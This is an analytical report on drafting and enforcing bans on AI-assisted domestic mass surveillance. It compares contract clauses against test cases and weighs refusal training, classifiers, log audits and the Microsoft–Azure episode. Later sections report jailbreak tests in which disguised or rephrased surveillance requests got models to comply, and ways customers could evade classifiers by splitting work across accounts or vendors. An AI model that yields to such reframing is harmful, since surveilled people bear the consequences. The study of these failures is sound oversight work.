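> Surveillance is "domestic" if it covers people in the United States, whatever their nationality, or US persons anywhere. If the customer does not know who or where the people in a large group are, it must estimate from a sample how many are in the United States or are US persons. Domestic surveillance is "mass" if, in any twelve months, it covers more than 1,000 people, or more than 50 people whom the customer chose because of where they live, an event they attended or a group they belong to. Tasks with a common purpose count together, whoever runs them. A person counts if the model searches for, assesses or identifies them, even if the output leaves them out. The count excludes announced security checks at the customer's own buildings and statistics that do not single anyone out.

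The 300 protesters would exceed the limit of 50. The 40,000 donors to the suspect charity would exceed the limit of 1,000, so surveillance of them would count as mass even though the agency had facts about each donor. Both limits are arbitrary, and an agency could profile 49 members of a mosque without breaking this rule, so a developer that also objects to smaller abuses needs a separate rule for them. The definition would also need an exception for warning large numbers of hacking victims.

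It also leaves out an American whom the model comes across in a foreigner's inbox but neither assesses nor identifies. An agency could therefore have a model read millions of Americans' emails to foreign targets and stay well below both limits. A critic of Section 702 would call that mass surveillance. But if each of those Americans counted, the agency would pass 1,000 almost immediately and could hardly use the model for foreign intelligence.

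## Which wording gives the right answer in known cases?

A developer can test a draft ban before anyone signs it, by listing things that agencies have done or plausibly might do and checking which of them the draft forbids. Most people who want a ban on mass surveillance would want it to cover these three:

- An agency has a model trace chains of contacts through nearly everyone's phone records, as the NSA's software once did.
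- An agent has the model search stored messages for 133 people whom police arrested during protests.
- An agency buys a year of location histories for every phone in a city and asks the model where each owner lives, works and worships.

Many of the same people would allow these four:

- translating Viktor's messages, including the ones from Dana;
- finding 4,000 Americans in files that foreign hackers stole, so that the agency can warn them;
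- reading the log of an agency's own searches and flagging those that broke the rules;
- blacking out Americans' names in a secret court opinion before the government publishes it.

Two more cases are contested. In one, an FBI agent searches for the Detroit number that a foreign bomb-maker keeps phoning. In the other, a military base near the route of a planned march has the model read public posts by 20,000 people and report when the march will start and how many are coming.

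### Five clauses and nine cases

For the test, each type of clause is as short as possible:

- Lawfulness: the customer may not use the model for unlawful surveillance of US persons.
- Intent: the customer may not intentionally use the model for surveillance of US persons.
- Collection: the customer may not use the model to collect information about US persons.
- Use: the customer may not use the model to analyse information about US persons, however it got the information.
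- Scale: the customer may not use the model for surveillance of more than 1,000 US persons.

"Surveillance" here means looking for, following or examining particular people, in new data or old. A real agency would dispute this definition, but keeping it fixed makes it easier to see which errors come from the rest of the clause. No court has ruled on these clauses, so the verdicts are this report's own analysis, and readers may well weigh the contested cases differently.

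| Case | Sensible answer | Lawfulness | Intent | Collection | Use | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's phone records | Forbid | Permits (wrong) | Unclear | Permits (wrong) | Forbids | Forbids |
| 133 protesters | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids | Permits (wrong) | Forbids | Permits (wrong) |
| A city's location histories | Forbid | Permits (wrong) | Forbids | Permits (wrong) | Forbids | Forbids |
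| Translating Viktor's messages | Allow | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids (wrong) | Permits |
| Warning 4,000 hacking victims | Allow | Permits | Forbids (wrong) | Permits | Forbids (wrong) | Forbids (wrong) |
| Checking the search log | Allow | Permits | Unclear | Permits | Forbids (wrong) | Unclear |
| Blacking out names | Allow | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids (wrong) | Permits |
| The Detroit number | Contested | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
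| Public posts about a march | Contested | Permits | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear |

The lawfulness clause does best, giving the right answer in five of the seven uncontested cases. But a clause that forbade nothing would get four right, and the two cases the lawfulness clause gets wrong affect far more people than the protester searches. The word "unlawful" causes both errors. FISC judges approved the phone records programme for years, so a developer with this clause would have had little basis to object until an appeals court ruled against it in 2015. Agencies also consider their purchases of location data lawful. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a worse example. A model could go through data the government has bought and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which would be legal today, according to the post.

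The clause forbids the protester searches only because the FBI's court-approved rules set a standard that those searches failed to meet. The developer would still have to find out about the searches.

The collection clause wrongly permits all three of the cases most people want banned, including mapping where a whole city worships, because the agency already has the data when the model starts work. The only case it forbids is the one where the model itself fetches public posts so a base can find out when a march starts. Defining "collect" to include gaining access to data would make the clause about as broad as the use clause.

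The use clause forbids all nine cases. The phrase "analyse information about" is too broad because it also covers redaction, where a model has to read a name before blacking it out.

Critics usually say that intent clauses permit too much, and the phone records case supports them. The NSA deliberately collected everyone's records, but it was looking for terrorists' contacts, so its lawyers could argue that it wasn't intentionally watching anyone else. But "intentionally" can also forbid too much. An agency looking for hacking victims intends to find Americans, so the clause could forbid the search regardless of its purpose. The search log case is unclear for a similar reason, because the auditor deliberately examines what the agency's staff have been doing, and most of them are US persons.

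The scale clause gives the wrong answer in two cases because of its numerical limit. A limit of 1,000 allows surveillance of the 133 protesters and blocks a warning to 4,000 victims. Lowering the limit to 100 would fix the first error but not the second.

The rows for the location histories and the hacking victims are identical, so no combination of these five clauses using "and" or "or" can forbid one and allow the other. An agency that maps a city and an agency that warns victims may both be acting lawfully and deliberately, using data they already hold on thousands of people. The cases differ in what the model produces and what the agency does with it, but none of the five clauses mentions either.

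Joining a ban's conditions with "and" also narrows the ban, because each added condition lets more uses through. OpenAI's amendment forbids a use only if it is surveillance and is intentional, and on the narrow reading only if it is also unlawful.

### Naming techniques, as the EU does

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly avoids defining surveillance and instead bans particular practices, listed in Article 5. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. Employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions from cues such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, that someone will commit a crime. They also may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapping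 victim.

An engineer can often tell whether a system does one of these things without first settling what surveillance is.

The European Commission published guidelines on the list in February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They run to well over a hundred pages and contain many worked examples. In one, a forbidden system predicts terrorism solely from details such as a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Under the guidelines, scraping is untargeted when it doesn't focus on a particular person or group, so the ban on untargeted scraping doesn't cover a tool that collects pictures of one named person. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but a company can compare its system with the examples, which is much easier than interpreting a phrase like "mass surveillance".

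The list also has wording problems. The ban on live facial recognition doesn't cover police who film a march and run the faces through a database the next day, though other restrictions apply. Another ban covers assessments based "solely" on a personality profile, so police could avoid it by adding some other fact, although the Act's exception for assessments that support human judgement requires objective facts linked to a crime.

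A list also leaves out whatever its drafters didn't think of or couldn't agree on. Article 5 doesn't mention phone records, stored messages or bought location histories, so it would miss the three cases that most people want banned. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing, and a developer could easily do the same.

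Anthropic's public policy already forbids some similar techniques, including scoring people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, and using biometric data to infer things like political opinions or trade union membership. The biometric rule wouldn't cover using Dana's phone location to work out that she went to a union meeting, so Anthropic would have to rely on its rule about tracking.

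### An American list

A US bill applies this method to the Pentagon, and its list fits intelligence work much better. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). In the U.S. Senate draft (2026), the Department may not use AI on information about a US person in the United States for any of these purposes:

1. identifying the person across datasets;
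2. tracking them or analysing their "pattern of life";
3. analysing links between them and other people;
4. giving them a risk score or threat score;
5. creating a watchlist, dossier or similar record about them;
6. selecting them for attention from investigators.

The bill defines pattern-of-life analysis as using data over time to infer or map someone's habits, movements, associations or routines. It defines the records in the fifth item as those organised mainly around "an identified or identifiable individual". The word "identifiable" covers a location file with numbers in place of names.

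If the Pentagon were the agency in each of the nine cases, this list would forbid the phone chains and the search of 133 protesters' messages for foreign contacts as link analysis, and the location histories as pattern-of-life analysis. It would allow blacking out names, and it would allow translating Viktor's messages because the purpose is to learn about Viktor.

The bill's answer is less clear for the hacking victims. The sentence containing its cybersecurity exception ends with "undertaken to protect" and a list of the Department's own networks and defence infrastructure. If those words apply to the whole sentence, the exception doesn't cover warning an ordinary hospital in Ohio. The bill may also rule out the log check. A model that flags an NSA analyst's improper searches is selecting a US person for attention from investigators, which the bill allows only with express authority in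 federal law and a documented reason. But the bill also requires the Department to keep logs for oversight of its most sensitive AI systems, so it presumably isn't meant to stop a model from reading them.

It is also unclear which of the six bans that requirement for legal authority applies to. The draft prints "unless such activity is expressly authorized by Federal law" inside the sixth item. If the words apply only to that item, the other five bans have no such exception, so the Pentagon couldn't use AI to track an American spy even with a court order, unless one of the bill's other exceptions applied. The drafters may have meant the words to cover all six items, and could make that clear by starting them on a new line after the list.

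The bill separately forbids using public, bought or leaked data when the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections. An agency that buys location data because it's cheap could say its primary purpose is to save money. This loophole matters less because the list of techniques also covers bought data. But the list protects only US persons located in the United States, which leaves out both Dana's brother in Toronto and the nursing student in Ohio.

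### What other drafters propose

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes six recent Senate bills on military AI, including Gillibrand's. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, is much shorter. It forbids the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people inside the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. Because the source of the data doesn't matter, the bill deals well with bought data and with messages collected from someone else's inbox. It also protects the nursing student, because it covers anyone in the country.

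However, Slotkin's bill requires a legal basis but doesn't mention facts. Police had arrested each of the 133 protesters, and a lawyer might call an arrest an individual basis for a search, even though the arrests gave the FBI no reason to expect foreign intelligence in the protesters' messages. The requirement would work better if the agency needed facts about each person that were relevant to its purpose. The bill also bars using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, so an agency watching a march could say it was also checking for traffic problems.

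The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, has a stricter rule. It would require a warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, before the Pentagon uses AI to monitor or profile anyone reasonably believed to be in the country. But the same sentence makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". An agency that has obeyed the law therefore doesn't need the warrant, so the clause works much like a lawfulness clause.

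That exception has a reasonable purpose. A FISA order against a suspected spy requires probable cause that he is a foreign agent, not necessarily that he has committed a crime, so a strict warrant rule would have blocked some surveillance that a court had approved. The drafters could have solved this by excepting surveillance under a court order that names the person. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on using the military's AI for "mass surveillance" of people in the country. The clause contains neither word, and the summary's description of the ban omits the exception for lawful activities.

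This wording has gone further in Congress than the others. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed the Coons-Reed bill in its June draft of the annual defence bill, and that the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The House committee's version had less detail and deferred more to the Pentagon. The final text had not been published as of 4 December.

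In June, Representative Valerie Foushee offered a different wording in the House. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would deny funds for any AI system that the Pentagon uses for domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant" if a law enforcement officer did it. Comparing the agency with a police officer removes the argument that intelligence work has special needs. The amendment also relies on the Pentagon's privacy directive as it stood when the law passed, so the Department couldn't loosen the ban by rewriting the directive. It defines domestic surveillance to include activities inside the United States and those directed at US persons anywhere, so it protects both the student and Dana's brother.

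Read literally, though, Foushee's amendment forbids these activities even when the agency has a warrant, since wiretapping a suspect's phone still "would require a warrant" after a judge has granted one. It also says that it doesn't limit the Secretary of Defense's authority to conduct lawful foreign intelligence activities, which would probably exempt searches of Section 702 data, including some that worry critics most. Judges disagree about when a search of stored messages needs a warrant and haven't decided whether buying location data does, and the amendment wouldn't resolve either question.

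Proposals from outside Congress have different gaps. Wittes' ban on covert bulk gathering exempts gathering done under a warrant or other legal process. It would probably have permitted the NSA's phone records programme, because the FISC orders used to get the records were legal process. Goitein's definition of a query would cover the searches for protesters in any system, however the agent retrieved their messages. But she wrote it for a law that would let agencies run such searches with a judge's approval, so a developer that borrowed it would still need to decide what approval to require and when to make exceptions.

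### A sample clause in six steps

A single clause can combine the best parts of these proposals fairly well. It can name the techniques, as Gillibrand does, cover data from any source, as Slotkin does, and attach examples, as the Commission does. It can then use exceptions to allow a warning to hacking victims while still banning a profile of a city.

The first step is to specify the act:

> The customer may not use the model to search for, identify, track, score, rank or profile a protected person, or to write software that does any of these. Profiling means combining information into an account of someone's movements, relationships, beliefs, health or private life. A single question or instruction can breach this clause.

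The last sentence is there because "tracking" and "monitoring" may imply continuing activity. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, has raised this concern about OpenAI's contract. If he's right, asking once for a list of everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might be neither tracking nor monitoring. The words about software follow Anthropic's public policy and bar a customer from having the model build a tool that does the forbidden work without the model.

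Next comes the data:

> This applies to information from any source, including information that is public, bought, already in the customer's files, or obtained while targeting someone else. It also applies to records without names if someone could trace them to a person.

The clause also has to define whom it protects:

> A protected person is anyone in the United States, or a US citizen or lawful permanent resident anywhere. If the customer does not know who is in a large group, it must estimate from a sample how many of them are protected persons.

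The fourth step is scale. In the test, the number 1,000 caused errors because it decided whether the ban applied at all. It can do a smaller job:

> The ban applies even if only one person is involved. An exception marked "small numbers" does not apply to tasks with a common purpose if together they involve more than 1,000 protected persons in twelve months, or more than 50 whom the customer chose because of where they live, an event they attended or a group they belong to. This is true no matter who runs the tasks.

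An agency that goes over the limit therefore loses an exception, and one that stays below it still has to justify each search.

The exceptions do most of the work:

> 1. The customer may do anything that the person has consented to or that a court order naming the person authorises.
> 2. The customer may search for and assess small numbers of people if it has first recorded specific facts linking each person to a foreign power, terrorism or a danger to life, and a lawyer outside the investigation has approved.
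> 3. The customer may translate and summarise a foreign target's communications, and check whether the target has entered the United States. The output may include only the details about protected persons that a reader needs to understand the foreign intelligence.
> 4. The customer may look for people in order to warn them if specific evidence shows that they are victims or targets of an attack. It may not use the results against them.
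> 5. The customer may check whether its own staff are following the rules, remove personal details from a document, research what people have done in a public or business role, and produce statistics that don't single anyone out.
> 6. The customer may act on an imminent threat to life that the model incidentally detects during permitted work.

The second exception is the most debatable. It makes a lawyer's approval sufficient, whereas the stricter clause for searches of stored data required a court order or an emergency. A developer that agrees with the New York trial judge could delete the exception, but might lose the FBI as a customer.

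The sixth step is to include a rule for doubtful cases. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the side that drafted it, which might be the developer, so leaving doubts unresolved is risky.

> Words in this clause have their ordinary meaning, even if a law or an agency's manual defines them differently. If the customer cannot tell whether a particular person is protected, it must treat them as protected unless it has specific evidence that they are foreign and abroad. If it cannot tell whether a use is forbidden, it must compare the use with the attached examples and, if still in doubt, ask the developer before starting.

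The nine test cases, with an agreed answer to each, could be the first of the attached examples. They would also help the developer learn during negotiations how the customer interprets the ban. *All Lawful Use* suggests asking whether OpenAI's models would help with bulk analysis of data the government has bought about Americans. A customer that won't answer that question before signing probably interprets the ban differently from the developer.

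### The hardest cases again

The sample clause gives the right answer in all seven uncontested cases. It forbids the phone chains. The first exception doesn't apply to them because the FISC orders named phone companies, not their customers. The clause also forbids the city's location histories and allows the warning to the 4,000 victims, and no combination of the five simple clauses could do both. The agent can search for the Detroit number with a lawyer's approval, since the bomb-maker's calls are a specific fact about whoever answers it. The base can learn when the march will start and roughly how many people are coming, but it can't have a list of their names.

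The analyst's 300 summaries would be a breach unless he had facts and approval for each person. If he chose the 300 because they went to a protest, he would need court orders. The ranking of 100,000 Americans would be a breach in any case. Police could use the model to look for a missing child because they would have facts linking her to a danger to life. Anthropic's current public policy appears to forbid that search. An agency could no longer profile 49 members of a mosque just because 49 is below the limit.

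The clause still gets some cases wrong, such as the FBI's huge batch searches in 2021 for possible victims of Russian hackers. The FBI presumably didn't have specific evidence about each person, so the clause would forbid most of these searches, though many people would want the FBI to find the victims. An exception for finding possible victims would solve this, but agencies could also use it to justify searches like the one for 19,000 campaign donors. It's hard to see a wording that reliably separates the two, since both start with a long list of Americans and a claim that a foreign government may be interested in them.

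The limit of 1,000 is also a problem in terrorism cases. Even if investigators had specific facts about each of the 40,000 donors to a suspect charity, they would need a court order for every donor. People who consider this mass surveillance will think the requirement is right, but the investigators will disagree.

The exception for translating foreign targets' messages has the opposite problem, because it still lets a model read the messages of perhaps millions of Americans as long as the summaries leave out details like the surgery. The developer could cap how many inboxes the model reads, but then the agency couldn't use it for much of the foreign intelligence work that Amodei says he supports.

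Statistics can also reveal facts about one person. Suppose an agency asks how many people at Dana's insurance office went to the union meeting, and the answer is four. It then asks the same question about everyone in the office except Dana, and the answer is three. Neither answer identifies anyone, but together they show that Dana was there. The clause forbids this if the two questions are read together, but the agency could ask them weeks apart.

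An agency can also divide the work between companies. It could have one developer's model translate ten million messages, which might all come from foreign targets' inboxes, and then have another company's model rank the Americans who wrote them. The first developer would see just a very large translation job, and the ranking would breach its clause only if its own model did the ranking or wrote the software for it.

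## How could a developer tell that the ban was being broken?

A developer could read every request and still miss a breach. For example, an analyst might give a model 40 pages of emails and type "Summarise this file." The sample clause allows the summary if the emails come from Viktor's inbox, but probably not if they are everything the agency holds on Dana. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the pages seldom show how the agency got them, whether Dana is a US person or whether a judge approved the search.

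The developer could require the customer's software to label each file with the file's source, the legal authority for holding it and the exception the user relies on. A dishonest customer could write false labels, but an auditor could later check them against the agency's own records, which is much easier than working out what an analyst was thinking.

### Training the model to refuse

A developer can train the model itself to refuse surveillance requests. This helps most where the developer can't monitor the customer at all. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards in the software around a model apply only to the provider's own service. Restrictions in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are part of every copy.

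But the model has only the information in the user's messages and the files it is given. If an agent types that a court order names Dana, the model can't check this with the court. Accepting every such claim would make the refusal easy to get round, and rejecting them all would block work that the ban allows.

Tests suggest that models refuse much less often than one would expect from their developers' policies. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tried 110 surveillance requests on the public web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language. Hussain resent the other 22 with a short text meant to get around refusals, and eight of them succeeded. The remaining 55 requests used disguises such as fiction or a claim of official authority, and 40 of them succeeded.

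In one case ChatGPT wrote software that would secretly log a Telegram group's messages, map who knew whom and rank the ten most influential accounts. In another it said it couldn't help identify political dissidents, then described how a government would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to find a protest's organisers. Someone who checked only whether replies began with a refusal would have counted the second reply as a success.

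The 33 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT assists with surveillance in general, because Hussain chose the requests to bring out a range of answers, ran each one once, and couldn't find out which version of the model had replied. Some requests were also for things a city or company might lawfully want, such as a network of cameras. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven plain requests about physical infrastructure, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring, such as tracking journalists and activists. The model may respond more to how sinister a request sounds than to what the result could do.

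*The Dictatorship Eval* found something similar across several companies' models, using scenarios based on how authoritarian governments have behaved. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many direct requests, while Grok and DeepSeek refused fairly few. When the test hid the request inside innocent-looking code, every model complied. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

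Real users have had the same experience. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes two units linked to Iran's security agencies that used 16 Claude accounts. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it didn't refuse many of their software requests. One unit got help with a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-time tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. In China, Claude refused a user's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. When the user rephrased the request, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens to question, intercept or watch.

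A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model has learned the right rule. Liu and colleagues tested ten models by changing a single detail of a political request, such as the country. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the request concerned China. They also refused some requests for mild criticism that didn't involve organising people, although the models could distinguish criticism from organising. The strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

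A developer could use that method to test its own ban. It could ask a model to summarise Viktor's emails and then Dana's, or to find 4,000 people in order to warn them and then the same 4,000 in order to investigate them. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the forbidden requests but be useless for the permitted ones.

### A thousand false alarms

A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or answers and flags those that seem to break a rule. The developer can set it to block them immediately or send them to a person for review. The developer can also update the classifier without retraining the main model, and so respond fairly quickly to a new kind of misuse.

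Violations are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and ten of them break the ban. Its classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other requests.

| | Requests per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 9.9 |
| Permitted requests | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

Each day's flags would include about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so any given flag has roughly a 1% chance of being right. If the developer blocked every flagged request automatically, nearly everyone it blocked would have done nothing wrong. If people spent five minutes checking each flag, that would take 84 hours of work a day, or between ten and eleven full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but review only works if the reviewers can recognise a violation, and they often couldn't with a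 request like "Summarise this file".

An intelligence agency would be harder to screen than the general public, because its permitted work is full of names, phone numbers and other people's messages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of a million permitted requests, it would produce 20,000 false alarms. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more real violations.

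Even 0.1% may be optimistic. Hussain labelled all 110 ChatGPT replies by hand, and two other AI models then judged whether each reply had really helped. They disagreed with Hussain's labels in 4.5% to 15.5% of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. These cases were unusually difficult and unlike most ordinary traffic, so the figures can't be used as an error rate for a live service. But requests from an intelligence agency might resemble them fairly often.

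The example also counts requests, but the ban is about the people being surveilled. A classifier that catches 99% of ten daily violations misses one about every ten days. The missed request could be a search for a single name or an instruction to rank 100,000 Americans.

### Looking at the whole account

Reviewers can do much better if they look at everything an account has done. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 accounts that send 1,000 each. An innocent account gets about one false alarm a day, while an account responsible for all ten violations gets about 11 flags. If false alarms fell at random, one of the innocent accounts would reach ten flags in a day only about once in 25 years.

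False alarms cluster among certain users. A bank's fraud team, for example, will set off the same alarm every morning, but a reviewer has to investigate the team only once and can then treat its usual work as explained.

The advantage mostly disappears if the customer spreads the ten violations over ten accounts. Each account then gets about two flags a day, but so do many innocent ones. On a typical day, around 260 of the 1,000 accounts would have two or more. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, and investigators can sometimes link accounts by other means. In the "stability maintenance" cases, Anthropic noticed that two of the three operations shared a connection point on a commercial VPN.

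The companies' threat reports show what such patterns look like. One user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings. A single batch could pass for market research, but across the whole account Anthropic found a commercial surveillance platform that sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. It banned the user in June 2026, while the platform was still in a pilot. But Anthropic's safeguards were uneven, and it reports that in one of the Chinese cases Claude went along with the work over many sessions without anyone stepping in.

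OpenAI has banned people for surveillance work too, and often they wanted documents such as plans and proposals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Neither user used ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the Chinese government had used either tool.

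Surveillance can also be a small part of what an account is used for. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts whose users mainly produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy, but also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

A developer's records cover only its own service, so outside information helps a lot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that Chinese users involved in an apparent surveillance operation and a propaganda campaign seemed to have used, or tried to use, another American lab's models as well as OpenAI's. Each lab could therefore have seen only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) explains how investigators matched one user's description of tactics against dissidents to activity on the open internet. Companies also pass tips to each other,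 and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political propaganda account in Kenya.

None of this shows how many operations the companies miss. They choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't count the operations the companies never noticed.

A ban also does not always stop the surveillance. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards, and had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes dossiers. The finished platform runs on the government's machines with other models. Anthropic ended the consultant's access to Claude, but concedes that this did not affect the platform. Its head of threat intelligence told Axios that other users have moved to open models, which anyone can download and run, once Anthropic's safeguards got in their way too much. A ban on building surveillance tools is therefore most effective if the developer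 catches the work early.

### Can OpenAI verify what the Pentagon does?

Most of those users were on an ordinary commercial service and were hiding their purpose from the developer. The Pentagon is a known customer with a contract, and OpenAI argues that its arrangement lets it check compliance better than a usage policy alone would. The models run only in the cloud, on a service with safety software that OpenAI controls. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

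Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, has defended this approach, saying that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway" (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). By her account, the Pentagon didn't mind what the models refused and objected only to a company governing the Pentagon's operations through a usage policy.

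She has a point, because a refusal takes effect immediately, while a clause has no effect until somebody notices a breach. But someone still has to decide what the classifier should flag. If it flags the 300 summaries, the Pentagon could reply that searching stored data isn't surveillance, which Tech Policy Press notes has been the government's position for over a decade. OpenAI's published terms don't settle that argument, so its engineers would have to settle it when they set up the classifier.

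OpenAI's rule that its models run only in the cloud may help it detect mass surveillance, even if the rule does little to prevent it. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that the rule offers little protection, since mass surveillance needs so much data that hardly anyone could do it outside the cloud. That's a good reason to doubt that the rule prevents surveillance, but a weaker one to doubt that it helps with detection. In Mali, where the model ran on the government's own machines, no developer could watch it, update its safeguards or switch it off.

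On a classified network, the developer's usual review team can't open a flagged request. Only people with the right clearance can, and only if the government agrees they need to see it. If a classified service produced 1,000 false alarms a day, OpenAI would need about ten cleared people just to read them. OpenAI hasn't published how many cleared people it has, whether they can read users' requests, or how long anyone keeps the logs. The reviewers probably couldn't take a secret example back to the office to improve the classifier. The government, which is the customer here, grants and withdraws clearances, so it has a good deal of control over who inspects it.

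Staff on site can learn things that no classifier would, such as what analysts are trying to do, which shortcuts they take and which refusals annoy them, but they miss whatever happens when they aren't there. An engineer whose job is to keep the customer happy is badly placed to report that customer, so the people who check for breaches should have a different boss from the people who help with the software. The checkers also need a lawful way to report what they find, because a cleared engineer who discovers the 300 summaries may not be free to describe them to an executive without clearance.

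Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the contract's loose wording would let the company's leaders avoid lying to staff if the Pentagon used the model in a lawful way that the leaders didn't know about. Her comment, which Glover also reports, was about the February text and its word "unconstrained". The March amendment is stricter but adds no duty to tell OpenAI's leaders anything.

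Breaches of the promise to keep the NSA and similar agencies off the service could also be hard to detect. Laperruque asks in Tech Policy Press what would stop such an agency from having another part of the Pentagon run a task on its behalf, and how joint task forces would be handled. The request would come from an ordinary army command, so a classifier would not flag it as unusual. OpenAI could learn who wanted the work only if the Pentagon had to record that.

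Based on the public evidence, OpenAI can probably detect someone who openly asks its model to profile Americans by name, but it probably can't verify where a file came from, whom a summary is for, or what happens to the answer. Because the ban depends on those facts, "independently verify" overstates what OpenAI can do.

### Resellers and missing logs

Many customers reach a model through another company, such as a cloud provider or a contractor that has built the model into its own product. Anthropic applies its usage policy to these users too. But the developer may know only the contractor's name, and thousands of people's requests may arrive through a single account. Reviewing that account because of one suspicious request could mean examining the requests of many people who had nothing to do with it.

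The developer can ask the reseller to attach a code to each user's requests, so that reviewers can follow one person's requests over time without needing to know who that person is. The reseller would keep the real identities and would have to investigate when the developer raised a concern. A reseller that sells mainly to one agency may be reluctant to do this.

Some customers also insist that the developer keep no record of their requests, often for good reasons. A spy agency's requests, for example, reveal what it wants to know, and a hacker could steal the records. Without records, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review an account's history or audit its requests later.

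A reasonable compromise is for the customer to hold the logs on its own secure system while the developer holds a fingerprint of each entry. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the entry and some random data stored with it. The code doesn't reveal the text, but if someone later edits or deletes the entry, the auditor will find that the codes no longer match. Fingerprints can't show that the entry was true when the customer wrote it, or that every task has an entry. To check for missing entries, the developer could compare the number of entries with the number of requests its servers handled.

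### What Microsoft found without opening a file

Microsoft has already had to enforce a mass surveillance ban against a military customer without looking at the customer's data. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance.

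Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff on 25 September that the company had switched off some of the unit's services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said investigators had used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

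Those records couldn't show what was in the recordings. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources, who were outside Microsoft, had information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. So Microsoft acted after the newspaper told it where to look. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the outside law firm, Covington & Burling, never opened the customer's content either, and that its factual findings did not change afterwards.

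The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* lists the failure to examine the data among the issues the inquiry left open. That's fair, but a cloud company that searched customers' files whenever someone accused them of wrongdoing would also threaten privacy. Microsoft sensibly handled the incomplete evidence by giving the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. A developer's contract could require the customer to explain usage records that give good grounds for suspicion, and state that the developer may suspend the service in the meantime.

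Usage records are better for detecting violations of a ban on mass surveillance than of most other bans, because mass surveillance usually involves processing a lot of data. A developer can see that an agency sent ten million documents in one night without reading any of them. It can't tell from the volume whether the model translated the documents or ranked the people who wrote them, but it can ask the agency about that night's use.

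The decision seems to have had little effect on the surveillance. According to Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, and Amazon didn't respond to a request for comment. Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had backed everything up before losing access, according to Lawfare. The officials had an obvious interest in making the loss look small, but their claim is plausible because the unit had about seven weeks' warning.

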